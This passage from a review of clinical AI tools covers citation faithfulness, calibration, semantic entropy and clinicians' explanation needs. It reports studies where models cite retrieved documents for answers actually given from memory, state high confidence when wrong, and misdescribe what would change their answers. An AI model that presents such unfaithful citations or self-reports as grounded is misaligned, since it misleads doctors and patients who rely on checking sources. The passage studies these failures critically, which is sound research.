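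Counting a response as supported only if every statement in it is supported is a strict test. If an answer makes ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 60%. A doctor reading such an answer needs to know which statement lacks support, such as the dose or a remark about how common the disease is.

The verdicts are also uncertain. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, trained a small model to judge whether a biomedical article supports a claim. On average over five datasets, it agreed with the existing labels about 73% of the time, close to GPT-5's result. Some of the disagreements were due to mistakes in the labels. People find the task hard too. When three annotators with biomedical training judged 100 claims as supported, contradicted or neither, each matched the verdict they later agreed on in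 only 73 to 78 cases.

With this model as the judge, GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o but had a similar rate of hallucinations. The citation format the researchers requested made a large difference. Jin and colleagues also applied their model to human-written clinical practice guidelines. They manually checked 100 of the citations it flagged and confirmed that a substantial share didn't support the guideline's statement. Readers of traditional sources therefore face some of the same problem.

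The largest recent comparison of clinical search tools measured which answers physicians preferred, not whether the cited sources supported those answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence did best on all five criteria. Its largest lead was on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points.

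But in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they could hardly check the sources. Physicians who did see the citations gave similar ratings overall. Physicians agreed on which answer was easier to verify barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.09). OpenEvidence also ran the survey, using questions its own users had asked, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another study, with 12 graders from a single institution, favoured general models.

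### Did the model use the source?

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that its developer had trained for RAG. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it without context to another document. The model cited this other document for the phrase in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one that the model had considered relevant but not cited. The model apparently often chose citations by matching words. The result doesn't prove that its answer came from memory, because the original source was still among the documents.

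Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test on general-knowledge questions. They looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contains the false number, the model used the passages, and if it repeats the original, the model answered from memory. For apixaban, a researcher could change 2.5 mg to 3.5 mg in the retrieved label and check which dose appears in the answer.

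In one family of models, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). An 8-billion-parameter model from another family reached 15.7%. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers. Abbas and colleagues tested no larger models, so the rates for the big commercial ones could differ.

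The rates also depend on how implausible the false number is. The model with 14 billion parameters answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the researchers moved a year by 2 to 5 years, and 17.6% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200. In about a quarter of all cases, the same model gave the false number but added the right one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. A doctor would want this if the retrieved label contained a misprint, so answering strictly from the source isn't always best.

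A program that checked whether the passages supported each statement couldn't tell which answers the model had given from memory. A better program might have been able to in the experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the number the model remembered. But even a perfect check would fail in ordinary use, because the source usually agrees with what the model remembers.

ContextCite, which scores sentences by removing them, did no better than chance at this task. When a passage is removed, the model can still give the same answer from memory or from another passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to look inside the model, since identical text can come from a document or from memory. That is right for a single finished answer, but the tests with false numbers show that someone who can edit the documents may learn a good deal without looking inside the model.

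### Why support may be enough

If the label supports 2.5 mg for this patient, it does so whether or not the model used the label. For a rule the doctor can check, a citation the model never used can be as good as one it did use.

The main argument for treating traceability as the explanation of a generated answer is that a persuasive answer can seem clinically coherent even when its factual basis is incomplete. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals use software that links each statement to an identifiable, timestamped clinical source and distinguishes retrieved text from the model's own synthesis.

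Retrieval adds little accuracy for a strong model when the answer is already in its training data. On exam questions for which CORA's search found enough evidence, GPT-5 answered 92.7% correctly without the documents and 93.0% with them. A weaker model, Gemma 3, improved from 76.9% to 85.5%. On case reports published after the models' training, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points. For common questions, the main benefit of the sources may be that a doctor can check them.

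Tracing an answer to its sources still doesn't show what caused the answer. Peng and Feng add that listing sources doesn't make an answer traceable, and that a traceable answer can still be false. The source may be out of date or behind a paywall, or take so long to read that nobody checks it.

Whether the model used a source matters more when no single document settles the question. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug helps with a rare skin disease, and three small trials favour it while five do not. A model that already leans towards "yes" from its training could search for a passage that agrees and cite one of the three. The citation passes both checks because the trial is real and supports the statement, but the doctor doesn't learn about the five trials that don't favour the drug. This risk is small for the apixaban dose, because the label is the official source. Legal arguments are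 more like the skin disease example, and *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns against taking an LLM's legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

The case for traceability also assumes that doctors will use the sources well. Liu and colleagues' paper is a perspective and does not test this assumption, and the generative service at their hospital, in use since April 2024, has not had a prospective clinical validation. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security.

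### Forty-six physicians and CORA

Chanda and colleagues tested whether that security is justified. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each, which produced 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer. The software highlighted relevant sentences in the passages and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks.

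The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

CORA was right more often when physicians found supportive citations. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA's answers were correct for 92.9% of the questions where the majority found at least one supportive citation, and for 65.8% of the others.

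But apparent support had opposite effects when CORA was right and when it was wrong. The table uses the two rates of appropriate reliance, which were 64.3% and 64.6% overall.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

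When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk because the sources that should help doctors catch errors made them more convincing.

Judging by the same numbers, following a citation that seemed supportive was usually sensible. In each case in the table, either the physician or CORA was right at first. With apparent support, CORA was the one that was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Without it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 (67%), yet most physicians who were wrong kept their own answer. Following CORA every time would have produced 171 right answers in these 219 cases, compared with the physicians' 141. Telling doctors to distrust citations in general could therefore cause more wrong answers than it prevents. The balance would be less favourable on harder questions, because the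 study included only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence.

The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they rest on 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of about 17–53% and 79–100%. The physicians judged whether the passage supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer, and the researchers did not assign support at random. Some physicians may have read the passage more generously because the answer had already convinced them.

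The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the improvement. Some of the gain may have come from people reconsidering their first answers. An experiment that varied the correctness of the answers and the quality of the citations separately would help settle this.

A passage about the right disease or drug can look supportive even if it lacks the fact that decides the question. Suppose a model recommends 2.5 mg for the 84-year-old who weighs 72 kg and has normal creatinine, and cites a passage that lists age 80 or over as a criterion for the reduced dose. A doctor in a hurry might accept this without noticing that the label requires a second criterion. A source can also truly support a wrong answer, because a textbook can be out of date or disagree with the exam's answer key. Chanda and colleagues therefore go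 too far when they argue that no source could have done so for CORA's wrong answers.

### Quoting the exact passage

One remedy is to quote the source text that supports each statement. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 LLMs sections from four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, along with 222 questions an LLM wrote from them. Each model had to attach a short exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software then checked whether the quotation appeared in the source, and an LLM judged whether it supported the whole claim.

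| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Including claims fully supported elsewhere in the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the larger models copied accurately but quoted too little. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to lower the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Such a detail may well be correct. The last column suggests that much of the missing evidence was in text the model had already received, but the doctor would still have to look for it.

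The low scores partly reflect the instructions, which asked for short quotations. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to support every point of a claim, most improved somewhat, but a gap remained. Longer sentences also scored lower, since they contain more to support. Real questions may be harder than the test questions, which the researchers designed to be answerable from the guidelines.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* takes this further by splitting a long answer into single facts and tracing each one to a source. This suits statements like the aspirin advice, because a reader could see at once that no quotation supports the starting week.

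### The patient's record

A correct dose depends on the patient's data as well as the drug label, so a clinical tool should also cite the patient's record. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) proposes scoring separately whether the entries a model cites are real and whether they support its claims. To count as support, an entry must come from the right patient and visit, and its timing must fit the claim. A creatinine value from last spring may be real, but it would not support a claim about today's kidney function.

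### Marking what came from memory

Software can easily separate exact quotations from the model's own wording by checking the output against the source letter by letter. It is much harder to tell which of the model's own statements came from its training rather than the retrieved text.

Abbas and colleagues tried to detect these statements by comparing how the model predicted the disputed number with and without the documents. At best, 45% of the warnings were correct. If a false warning is as harmful as a missed case, adding the warnings makes the source labels less accurate overall. The method mostly detected what the model could produce without the documents, which is a poor guide to which source it used. One model could produce the original number without any documents for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

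### Declining when evidence is thin

Liu and colleagues suggest that a tool should refuse to answer, or ask a person for more information, when it doesn't have enough. But CORA's search rated its evidence as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%) and 437 of 998 questions from case reports (43.8%). A tool that answered only those would leave more than half of the questions unanswered.

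It is unclear how many errors this would prevent, because Chanda and colleagues left the other questions out of their comparisons. A strong model might answer many of them correctly from memory, in which case a tool could give the answer and clearly warn that its search found no adequate source.

Such a rule also depends on a thorough search. On Jeong's hardest questions, models tended to stop using their search tools, and blocking the tools barely changed the score of the model most prone to this. A system that declines to answer for lack of evidence would also need to decline when it abandons a search.

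## Can the model say how sure it is and what would change its answer?

A tool can decline to answer doubtful questions only if it has a way to measure its uncertainty. A doctor with time to check only two answers out of ten could use the same measure to choose which two.

### Three ways to get a number

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence estimate. If the model gives "2.5" a probability of 0.7, the software can display the dose with 70% confidence. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as a dose or the letter of an exam option. Free text spreads the probability over many phrasings, so "give 2.5 mg twice daily" and "use the reduced dose" each get a low probability even though they mean the same thing. Some vendors also withhold the probabilities.

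The software can also ask the model how certain it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) showed each model its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Anyone with a chatbot can do this, but the model generates the score like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared stated certainty with token probability on questions without a correct option. GPT-4o averaged 86% for stated certainty and 88% for token probability. A small Llama model's stated certainty averaged 97%, but the options it chose had an average token probability of 28%.

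In repeated sampling, the software sends the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. This requires neither the model's probabilities nor its own estimate of how sure it is.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of agreement comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It takes three steps:

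1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups. Suppose ten answers about the 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg fall into three groups:

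| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Warfarin instead | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. A program that compared only the wording would probably give 2.30 here too, because the model rarely writes the same sentence twice. Entropy also does not depend on which answer is most common, so seven answers of 5 mg and two of 2.5 mg would give the same 0.80.

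Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a right answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that semantic entropy also did best overall on clinical questions.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one case, the software counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a service was launched. For a long answer, the software first has to split the text into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

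### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 dosing questions:

- It states 90% confidence for 60 answers, and 48 of them (80%) are right.
- It states 70% confidence for the other 40, and 30 of them (75%) are right.

The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the answers:

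0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

A model can have a small calibration error even when its confidence figures don't help a doctor find the wrong answers. If it states 80% every time and is right 80% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but the doctor has no reason to check one answer rather than another. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) therefore also reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 100 dosing answers above have an AUROC of about 0.53, so their confidence figures would hardly help a doctor find the mistakes.

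### Results on medical questions

The models of 2024 stated high confidence almost regardless of whether they were right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 2,522 US licensing exam questions, and their typical stated confidence ranged from 90% to 100%. Token probabilities were a better indicator of whether an answer was right. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine, their AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

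These results imply that a doctor who checked only the GPT-4o answers with probabilities below the best cut-off would have checked about 28% of all its answers and found 87% of the errors. But the cut-off rounded to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 97% would have needed checking. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same questions, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

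Newer models state their confidence more accurately. Boie and colleagues asked six models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties, and the table gives four of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Part of each calibration error is due to chance. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would show an error of about 0.02. A model that states 80% and is right 90% of the time has an error of 0.10 because it is too cautious, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten.

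Averages can hide weak areas. The mean error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was usually right and slightly too cautious. When signs of Alzheimer's disease conflicted with signs of depression, it got only four of nine cases right, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine cases are very few, but a doctor would want a second opinion on cases like these.

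All these models date from 2025 or earlier. On general questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.141 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The error was 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A hospital that switches to a cheaper version should therefore measure calibration again.

Exam questions are also easier to score than free text. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models explained radiology findings to patients, and 88.4% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence.

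### When the right answer is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models can identify questions they can't answer. On 500 ordinary exam questions, GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, and its stated confidence averaged 80.9%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in only 19.2% of cases, and GPT-4o in 38.2%.

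GPT-5's confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The test was slightly unfair because the questions still contained all the information needed to answer them, and only the right option was missing. "None of these" would have been a more accurate label.

In another test, the researchers added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to the questions. Confidence hardly changed. The researchers consider this a failure, but the questions still contained all the clinical details and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model's confidence would not be expected to fall much.

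### When the model repeats its mistake

Comparing samples can only reveal errors that vary between them. If a model has learned from its training data that being 80 or older is enough on its own for the reduced dose, it may recommend 2.5 mg in all ten samples for the 84-year-old who weighs 72 kg. The entropy would be zero even though the dose was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method only for arbitrary errors.

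In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and rejected questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.3. Their filter would have rejected the apixaban example, which has an entropy of 0.35 with the base-10 logarithms they used. Accuracy was 51.7% on all the questions and 76.3% on the 334 that remained after filtering. By these figures, the filter removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and let 79 wrong ones through.

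The filter failed with GPT-4.1 on questions about abnormalities, which matter most for a diagnosis. The model answered 31 of 125 questions consistently enough to pass the filter, and 3 of those 31 answers were correct.

Larger models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine open models of different sizes on general and scientific questions. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but errors repeated in all 15 samples were about as common or slightly more so. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors. It was bound to do poorly, because it measures variation between samples and these errors had none, but token probabilities and the models' own judgments also did worse on them.

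Disagreement between two models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, because different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which one model repeated an error, a larger model from another family repeated the same error on only 9.6%.

Another option is to challenge the answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from a small model. All eight agreed at once on 746 exam questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The researchers then had the system search for evidence against its answer and reconsider. Across their tests, 14.0–26.5% of wrong answers changed, as did 3.3–5.5% of right ones. Even at the most favourable of these rates, the challenge would change about 27 of the 100 wrong answers and 21 of the 646 right ones, so most of the errors would remain.

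Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight written reasons supported one another. The system's error rate fell to 9.0% when it answered only the 55% of unanimous questions that scored best. Wang and colleagues also set the cut-off to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the error rate won't exceed a maximum. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, which a hospital can't assume when its patients differ from those in exam questions.

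### Which measurement to recheck

A doctor can use a confidence figure to decide whether to check an answer, but not where to look. Counterfactual explanations can help with that. If f(x) is the dose the model outputs for record x, we look for a plausible record x′, as close to x as possible, with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

For the first patient in the next table, the dose changes only if two of the three facts change together. The date of birth is rarely wrong, so the two to check are weight and creatinine. If the doctor weighs the patient again and confirms 55 kg, an error in the creatinine can no longer affect the dose. The other two patients need different checks.

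| Patient aged 84 | Dose on the US label | Smallest plausible change that alters it | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 kg, creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | 2.5 mg | Weight above 60 kg and creatinine below 1.5 | Either one, if the result confirms the record |
| 58 kg, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | 2.5 mg | Weight above 60 kg | Weight |
| 72 kg, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL | 5 mg | Creatinine of 1.5 or more | Creatinine |

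The counterfactual also depends on the rule. If the first patient is a man in Australia, a creatinine of 1.72 instead of 1.7 would put his kidney function just below the Australian limit of 25 mL/min, so his doctor should recheck the creatinine even after confirming the weight.

### Producing these statements for generated text

For a fixed rule, a program can calculate the smallest change. For a generative model, it has to search:

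1. Decide what counts as a different answer, such as a different dose rather than different wording.
2. List the facts in the record that could realistically be wrong or change.
3. Change one fact at a time and run the model again, several times for each version because the answers vary.
4. If no single change alters the dose consistently, try pairs.

With ten facts and one alternative value for each, there are 10 single changes and 45 pairs, so running each version ten times would take 550 model calls. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses a related method for diagnoses. It edits findings in a case and measures how much the model's confidence in each competing diagnosis shifts, which is useful even when the top diagnosis stays the same.

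For a contrastive explanation, the software can compare the probabilities of two answers. If the model gives "2.5" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3, the ratio is about 2.3. If changing the weight to 72 kg makes both probabilities 0.5, the ratio falls to 1, so the low weight had raised the probability of the reduced dose relative to the full one.

Asking the model what would change its answer takes much less work, but the reply is only a prediction about its own behaviour. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such predictions by giving the model the changed input. The best models could nearly always suggest a change that altered their answer, but it was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually suggested one that was too small to work.

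In the apixaban case, a reply of the first kind might be "I would recommend 5 mg if the patient were 45, weighed 90 kg and had a creatinine of 0.8". This is true but doesn't help the doctor decide what to recheck. A reply of the second kind might be "I would recommend 5 mg if the patient weighed 62 kg". A doctor who believed this could waste time reweighing the patient, or wrongly change the dose if the new weight were 62 kg.

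Running the model again with a weight of 62 kg would show whether the reply is faithful. If the dose stays at 2.5 mg, the model's claim about itself was false. If it changes to 5 mg, the claim was true, but the new dose breaks the label's rule because age and creatinine are still enough for the reduced dose. The doctor also needs to compare the new answer with the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns against combining two abilities in one score, because a model may cite facts that support its current answer but fail to name a realistic change that would justify a different one.

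Models may also misjudge how much a new finding matters. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which ten models rated how new information affected a diagnosis. Compared with clinicians, the models chose the most extreme ratings too often and "no effect" too rarely.

### Few studies with clinicians

There seem to be few controlled studies in which clinicians see confidence figures or counterfactuals from a generative model. Boie and colleagues cite an experiment in which expressions of uncertainty reduced users' overreliance on an LLM, but they did not test this with clinicians.

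The closest study of counterfactuals used a different kind of model. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to rate explanations for ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness. The model, a network of probabilities linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms, chose between epilepsy, fainting and psychogenic seizures. Each explanation took one of three forms:

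- two findings that supported the diagnosis
- changes that would have led to each of the other diagnoses
- findings that ruled out the other diagnoses

The physicians found the supporting findings the easiest to understand and the most plausible. But when a finding that had influenced the model wasn't on the medical experts' list of relevant findings, the researchers replaced it with one that was. This probably made the supporting findings more plausible and certainly made them less faithful to the model, so the comparison with counterfactuals wasn't quite fair. The study also measured the physicians' opinions, not whether the explanations improved diagnoses.

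Most of the physicians would not have used any of the three forms to explain a case to a colleague, although their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the diagnosis was, and would want both.

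## What do clinicians ask to have explained?

The physicians who judged a system's explanations of its diagnoses for sudden loss of consciousness wanted to know how reliable the system was, as well as why it had chosen a diagnosis. Clinicians in other interviews and surveys made similar requests. Most of them were discussing programs that output a risk or a label, because researchers seem rarely to have asked clinicians about explanations of a generative model's own answers.

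### Reasons in clinical terms

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinical workers, 25 of them nurses and only three of them physicians. The system under discussion reads the admission note of a patient in intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Participants saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation:

- words highlighted by LIME, a method that removes or alters words and measures how the prediction changes
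- words highlighted according to the predictor's attention weights
- three similar past patients who had the predicted outcome
- the three main reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4

Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

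GPT-4 had the admission note and the predicted outcome but no access to the predictor's computation. The explanation clinicians liked most was therefore GPT-4's own argument about the patient, which could be medically sound without describing what the predictor had used. Hou and Wang had also checked the examples for obvious mistakes, so the survey doesn't show how clinicians react to fluent but wrong explanations.

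Clinicians can also get explanations in clinical language that stay linked to the predictor. The program in *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses interview transcripts to classify whether young people are at high risk of psychosis. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated how easy it was to interpret seven presentations of the program's Shapley values, on a scale from 1 to 5.

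| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence for a symptom | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one written summary | 4.32 |

The large gap is between single words and symptoms such as "ideas of guilt", while the four formats with sentences differ little. An LLM wrote the summaries from influential passages and added a quotation from the interview. Another LLM had rewritten the interview in the third person before the classifier read it, so without a quotation in the patient's own words, a clinician would be checking one model's paraphrase of another's.

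Clinicians need more from an explanation than medical vocabulary. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. Ten of the 14 wanted useful data, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure. One nurse objected to length of stay as a reason for an alert, since staff already know that long stays bring complications. Length of stay may well have influenced the prediction, so a faithful explanation could list it first and still be of no use to the nurse.

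Very simple explanations can also raise doubts. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians importance scores, counterfactuals and short rules for a toy example. The scores seemed too simple to be believable. Clinicians often questioned a tool's assessment because they had much information about the patient that the tool lacked, according to *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), a review of 21 qualitative studies. They mainly valued information they did not already have, such as the likely effect of a possible treatment.

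### What to do with the output

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviewers showed them three documents describing the same prediction model. The clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One suggested that a tool should indicate if it does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30.

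The clinicians found it hard to use the AUC (also called the AUROC), the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular question. Others wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment on.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same interviews and draws a sharper contrast between clinicians and AI experts. Clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output and how much weight to give it against their own judgment, while the experts concentrated on performance figures and technical settings. This slightly overstates the difference, because in the first paper the experts also wanted clinicians to know about the training population and uncertain cases, and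 one criticised developers for chasing a higher AUC. Since both papers rely on the same 16 people, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Clinicians have wanted help with the next step for at least several years. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020), focus group participants asked for explanations that emphasised information they could act on. Some of them recognised multiple organ failure from a list of risk factors. One of the Australian nurses wanted the tool to make this kind of inference and warn of sepsis, not just of a high temperature or heart rate.

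Some clinicians test for themselves how a tool behaves. One in the Dutch interviews would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This counterfactual can reveal how strongly the output depends on age, but acting on the result is riskier. For the 84-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, entering 70 would change the apixaban dose from the correct 2.5 mg to 5 mg, although the drug label makes no exception for fit patients.

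The Dutch participants wanted specific warnings about a tool's limits. Some AI experts proposed pop-ups or software that blocks the tool's use for patients outside the intended group. The clinicians disagreed about these proposals, partly because people stop reading pop-ups and partly because some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves when a tool applies.

### Proof first, but reasons too

For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) surveyed 41 health professionals in the Spanish region of Navarra and interviewed six. The professionals ranked clinical validation and bias control above explainability as grounds for trusting an AI system. They still wanted explanations in every clinical context, and cared more about medical evidence and consistency with clinical protocols than about clarity or simplicity. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues conclude that explanations mainly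 help clinicians reason and are not the main source of trust. Only 21 of the 41 had used AI before, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

Participants in the US survey similarly suggested adding confidence levels and references to protocols such as those of the American Heart Association. Explanations that showed similar past patients were the least popular for everyday use, but they increased trust more than either kind of highlighting, perhaps because real cases look like evidence.

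Participants in the Australian interviews also put accuracy first. Rahman and colleagues showed them two correct alerts, each with explanations from two methods. For one alert, only one explanation included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. For the other, both explanations included it but ranked it differently. Participants were not very concerned about these differences because they would examine the patient anyway, and six said or implied that an accurate prediction mattered more than an accurate explanation.

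On a real ward, however, nobody knows yet whether an alert is correct, and the study can't show whether conflicting explanations would help staff recognise a false alarm. The result may not extend to prescriptions either, because a wrong dose can go straight into the record, whereas an alert sends someone to see the patient. One senior doctor trusted such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

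Clinicians may also say they want explanations more often than they read them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open the explanation only if the predicted risk conflicted with their own impression. This saves time, but a doctor who did this and made the same mistake as the model about age and the apixaban dose would not open the explanation that reveals it.

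### Urgency, experience and role

One participant in the US survey said that highlighting saves time, while written reasons offer more depth when there is time to read them. Seven of the 14 Australians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. The Dutch clinicians favoured layers, with a short summary on the screen and details on request. For apixaban, the first layer could be one sentence:

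"2.5 mg twice daily: age 84, weight 55 kg and creatinine 1.7 mg/dL meet all three criteria, and the label requires two."

A click could then open the passage from the label, the dates of the measurements and the tool's error rate on similar questions.

Six of the Australians said that the need for an explanation also depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. A nurse contrasted assigning a bed with telling pneumonia from another lung disease.

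Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, and that the need fades as people get used to a tool. Both are plausible, but only two participants mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations. The researchers interviewed each person once about a prototype, so they did not observe anyone getting used to it.

A good explanation also has to remain reliable when clinicians pass it on to others. One participant in the US survey compared the written reasons to a nurse's note for a doctor, and another thought they could help staff explain a prognosis to relatives. But a junior doctor in Australia worried that such tools become bargaining chips between clinical teams, because colleagues trust written data over someone's intuition. An explanation that is easy to repeat can also spread errors between teams.

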